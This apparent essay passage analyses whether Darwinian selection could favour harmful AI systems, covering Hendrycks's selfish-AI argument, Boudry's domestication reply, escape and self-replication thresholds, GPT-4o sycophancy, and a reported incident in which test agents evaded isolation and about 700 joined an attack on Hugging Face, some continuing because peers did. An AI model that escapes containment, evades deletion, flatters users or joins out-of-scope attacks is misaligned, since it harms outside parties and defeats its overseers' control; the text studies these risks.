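| Model | Training data, design, learned behaviour | Developers build on earlier versions or imitate rivals | Developers choose what to release, and customers choose what to use |
| Prompt | Wording | Users and programs copy and edit prompts | Users keep the prompts whose results they like |
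| Agent (a model with its prompt, tools and files) | Any of these parts | Operators start new agents with the same parts | Operators run more copies of agents that earn more |
| Shared text, such as notes or messages | Goals, methods and claims | Agents read a text and pass on its content | More agents read some texts and act on them |

All four can meet Lewontin's conditions, but not automatically. A million copies of one model form a large population with no variation between models, so selection can act only on differences in the copies' prompts, tools and files. One unit can also succeed while another fails. For example, a text can spread among agents even if it leads their operators to shut them down.

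The conditions do not determine what selection favours. Pilgrim and colleagues' simulated markets met the conditions whether agents were penalised for errors or for length, but the two penalties had opposite effects on accuracy.

### Why competition might favour selfish systems

Hendrycks argues that competition will favour selfish AI systems. He calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps it to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not it intends this.

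His argument starts with competing companies and armed forces. AI is becoming cheaper and faster than human labour, so organisations that delegate more decisions to it gain an advantage. Checking its work takes time, and after months without a visible mistake the checks look like waste. Organisations that keep them fall behind. If all would be better off with everyone keeping the checks, the organisations face a Prisoner's Dilemma.

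Competition also affects which agents spread. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent only not to get caught. When breaking the law brings an advantage, only the second agent can benefit. An agent that is hard to remove from daily operations also tends to last longer than one that is easy to switch off. Where users can't judge the results, an agent that only seems useful may spread as successfully as one that is.

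Such selection can happen without any developer intending it. A few careful developers can't prevent it, because less restrained agents from other developers would still spread. Hendrycks refers here to Maynard Smith's point that selfish individuals can invade a population of altruists. He adds that AI generations could be very short, and that humans would lose influence over selection if AI systems designed their own successors.

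Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, citing the move from chess programs whose rules people could inspect to systems that learn for themselves and perform better, but are harder to understand. This example shows that developers will give up transparency for performance, but not that the resulting systems are selfish, since their users also benefited from the better performance.

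Part of the argument follows from defining selfishness as whatever helps a trait spread. Any trait that selection favours is selfish in this sense, including friendliness in dogs as well as deception. Whether AI systems will spread at people's expense is an open question, and the answer depends on what gets them copied. Suppose an agent's owner gains 10 when the agent breaks a rule and loses 100 if the violation is exposed. Rule-breaking then benefits the owner on average only if fewer than one in ten violations are exposed.

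### The comparison with domestic animals

Boudry and Friederich (2025), in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selection will therefore make them selfish. They argue that the conditions are a bare minimum, and that intelligent agents direct some of the processes that meet them more than others. Human breeders, for example, can select for traits that would be a handicap in the wild. Most dogs are friendly because people kept aggressive ones from breeding.

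Boudry (2025), in an essay also titled *The Selfish Machine*, defines domestication as human control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since many choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated because humans decide which ones to develop and release. Competition between companies doesn't change this if customers want safe products. He notes that aviation became much safer even though airlines compete, and adds that even hostile governments have no use for AI systems that turn against their makers.

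Aviation is a favourable example because crashes are highly visible and an airline that has one risks losing passengers. The incentive to prevent harm is weaker if the harm stays hidden or falls on people who aren't customers.

Control over reproduction also doesn't guarantee a good result, since a breeder who selects only for egg production may favour hens that injure their cage-mates. Each AI company controls its own models, but nobody controls the overall mix, which depends on the decisions of all the companies and their customers.

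Domestication works only as well as developers can find and correct unwanted traits. The Price equation, which Hendrycks uses to apply Darwinian reasoning outside biology, separates such corrections from selection:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is an individual's trait, w is the number of copies the individual leaves, and Δz is the average difference between its copies' trait and its own. Bars mark population averages. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect of changes made during copying.

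Suppose that half of all agents bend the rules (z = 1) and the rest obey them (z = 0). Rule-benders leave 1.2 copies for every copy that an obedient agent leaves, and developers correct a tenth of the rule-bending copies. In one generation, selection raises the share of rule-benders by 4.5 percentage points and correction lowers it by 5.5, so their share falls to 49 per cent. But as rule-benders become rarer, correction weakens faster than selection, and their share settles at 40 per cent. To eliminate them, developers would have to correct more than a sixth of the rule-bending copies in every generation.

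Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AI systems could gravely endanger human societies if domestication ends and they "go feral", reproducing without human supervision and competing to survive.

A single escape wouldn't necessarily start such a process. Suppose that each unauthorised copy makes 0.8 further copies on average before someone deletes it. One escaped system then leads to an average of five copies, including itself, and the lineage dies out. If the average rises above one, the lineage can keep growing. Selection could raise that average, because variants that avoid deletion for longer leave more copies.

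### The debate in 2026

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They argue that current trends may soon make AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution. Such systems could pass on what they learned and improve themselves by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. According to a press release from Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction.

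Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) answers that the world is further from such a scenario than they suggest. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he discusses techniques that repeatedly vary and select prompts or whole models. He counts these techniques as domestication because humans define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage.

*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) argues that breeding can go wrong too. As AI systems become more complex, humans can judge them only by their behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, if a system fails on average once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests have about a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures, but ten million tasks would produce about 1,000.

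Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or by exploiting weaknesses in their host computers. They accept that evolution didn't produce these abilities, but think the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible.

Boudry replied in *What Does AI Want?* that animal breeders also worked for millennia without understanding the biology. That is true, but a badly bred dog can harm only a few people, whereas every copy of a widely used model has the same flaws.

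His main objection is that deception in biology benefits the deceiver's genes, but how well a deployed language model deceives has no effect on its future copies. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly argues that language models lack the drives that natural selection gave organisms, and that their goals come from users' prompts.

This is a good reason not to assume that language models want to survive, but selection doesn't require them to. The agents in Pilgrim and colleagues' markets had no information about the payments, and quick, inaccurate ones still spread when agents paid for length. Boudry's claim about future copies is also too general. If customers prefer a version that misleads them, or if developers train the next version on users' ratings, deception can affect which behaviour spreads.

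Selection may therefore be dangerous even if it doesn't produce selfish motives. Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao (2026) titled their article in *Philosophy of Science* *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*.

The two sides are closer on policy than on the size of the threat. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. In their reply to him, Müller and colleagues argued from the precautionary principle that regulators shouldn't wait for certainty if the possible outcomes include the collapse of human society. Boudry then objected that restricting a technology also means losing its benefits.

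In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators need measurable thresholds before they can apply the distinction between breeders and ecosystems. They propose assessing both what a model can do and whether the whole system around it can evolve. One possible measure is the average number of further copies that an unauthorised copy makes.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes selection pressures that can arise without an escape, from training and from the choices of people who deploy and use agents. It lists three resulting problems: undesirable dispositions from competition, undesirable dispositions from human data, and undesirable capabilities.

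Models can learn a disposition by imitating what people have written, so it can become common without any competition between agents. If several companies train on similar data, their models may share a behaviour that has never competed with an alternative. Hammond and colleagues note that developers usually test AI systems in isolation, although the systems will increasingly interact. Such tests can't measure how one strategy fares against another.

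### User approval and sycophancy

Hendrycks warned in 2023 that training models on human approval could teach them to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The company withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. This may have weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users who tried the model seemed to like it, and OpenAI released it.

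In this case, training reinforced a style of response, and OpenAI then spread it by replacing the earlier version for its users. Users' immediate approval and OpenAI's decision to rely on it determined which style spread. Nobody's payoff included the later harm to a user who acted on bad advice.

This was competition between styles of response, not a Prisoner's Dilemma between models. Companies could face one if flattery won customers from rivals but left every company worse off once they all used it. The episode provides no evidence that this happened.

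The withdrawal supports Boudry's view that developers can remove traits they don't want. But the flattery was obvious enough for users to notice within days, and a milder form might have lasted longer.

### Crawlers that share a server

In March 2025 Drew DeVault, founder of the small code-hosting site SourceHut, published a complaint called *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face*. He wrote that crawlers, programs that download web pages automatically, were collecting data for language models and causing dozens of brief outages a week. They ignored the site's published rules for crawlers and used so many addresses that he struggled to tell them from ordinary visitors.

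A server's capacity is a common resource. A crawler that downloads more gets more data, while most of the burden falls on the site and its other visitors. If every crawler downloads more, the site may slow down or block them all, and each may get less than if all had held back. The crawlers' operators then face something like a Prisoner's Dilemma. Disguised crawlers worsen the problem because the site can't block only those that download too much. The same difficulty undermined cooperation in the large anonymous groups of language-model agents.

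A method of crawling could spread here, and operators would choose the method by how much data it gained them. DeVault's complaint shows the harm to his site, but it doesn't show that operators copied the method from more successful rivals, and they may have adopted it independently.

### Messages passed between agents

The clearest case of transmission between agents is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing agents that were supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

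Chassang describes how goals and methods passed from earlier agents to later ones. One agent posted its findings on the message board, along with a mistaken idea of how the test was scored. A later agent with the same task accepted the mistake, then began organising hundreds of other agents.

Published reports don't suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves. Chassang therefore compares the incident to the spread of memes, Dawkins's term for ideas that people copy from each other. A message spread if other agents read it and acted on it, so its spread didn't depend on a company's profit or an agent's survival.

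Success was probably only one reason for copying. One agent reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope of its task, but that it should continue because its peers were taking part. Another concluded that the attack was clearly unethical and refused. The ESS conditions don't apply when agents follow the majority regardless of payoff. To separate the influence of success from that of popularity, researchers would have to compare how often agents adopted successful and unsuccessful methods that were equally common on the board.

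The agents cooperated with each other, and the incident harmed a company outside the group, so it wasn't a Prisoner's Dilemma among the agents either.

By Boudry's criterion, the agents were still domesticated, since there is no sign that they reproduced on their own. But no human controlled which messages they passed on. Humans can therefore control how agents evolve without controlling how the texts they share evolve.

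Chassang compares AI agents to bacteria, which can pass antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria on small rings of DNA. Antibiotic doses too weak to stop bacteria favour resistant ones, and he argues that agents may similarly learn ways around weak safeguards and spread these methods through files. To contain them, operators would need to trace the files and keep other agents from reading them, as well as shut down the agents that wrote them.

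### A pledge to pause

Competition can also change the rules that companies set for themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

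A company that pauses alone may lose customers and influence while its rivals continue to develop the same technology. Which game the companies are playing also depends on how much a rival earns by continuing alone. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both pause when necessary and 1 if neither does, and a company that pauses alone earns 0. If its rival then earns 4, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and continuing pays more whatever the other company does. If the rival earns only 2, because the extra danger outweighs its lead, the game is a Stag Hunt, and each company would prefer to pause if it could rely on the other to do the same.

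Anthropic's decision is consistent with both games. In a Stag Hunt, companies might keep holding back as long as they could verify that their rivals had paused. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, they would also need a reason not to exploit a rival's pause, such as a penalty.

The new condition is similar to the strategy of Chassang's pragmatic enforcers, who give to humans only when giving doesn't threaten their position. However, this is adaptation rather than selection, because Anthropic revised its own policy, and its expected payoff under competition was probably part of the reason. Selection would require that companies with strict pledges failed more often, or that companies copied the policies of more successful rivals.

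### What it would take to find an ESS

To test whether a strategy is an ESS, researchers need to know what happens when a rare alternative enters a population using that strategy. Turner and Chao could estimate this for the virus phi-6, but nobody has published a comparable measurement for deployed AI systems. The four events described here involve changes in behaviour, but no one compared how fast two strategies spread when each was rare.

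A behaviour can be common without being evolutionarily stable. Developers may have trained it into all their models, or nobody may have tried the alternative. It may also have spread for reasons unrelated to how agents fare against each other, since a price cut or a new release can quickly change how many people use a model. If developers change the available strategies every few months, the population may never stay the same long enough for anyone to tell whether it is stable.

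An online marketplace for AI agents could run a more direct test. It could set up separate markets, instructing 5 per cent of bidders to be honest in some and 95 per cent in others, and the rest to exaggerate. If the owners of unsuccessful bidders then copied the instructions of successful ones, researchers could count how often each type spread. The majority's strategy would resist the minority's if the minority's share fell from its initial 5 per cent.

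Even this test would cover only one alternative strategy, while an ESS has to resist every alternative. To tell whether the stable population was inefficient, researchers would also have to compare bidders' average earnings in a market where every bidder is honest with those in a market where every bidder exaggerates. They would have to measure customers' losses separately, because those losses aren't part of the bidders' payoff.
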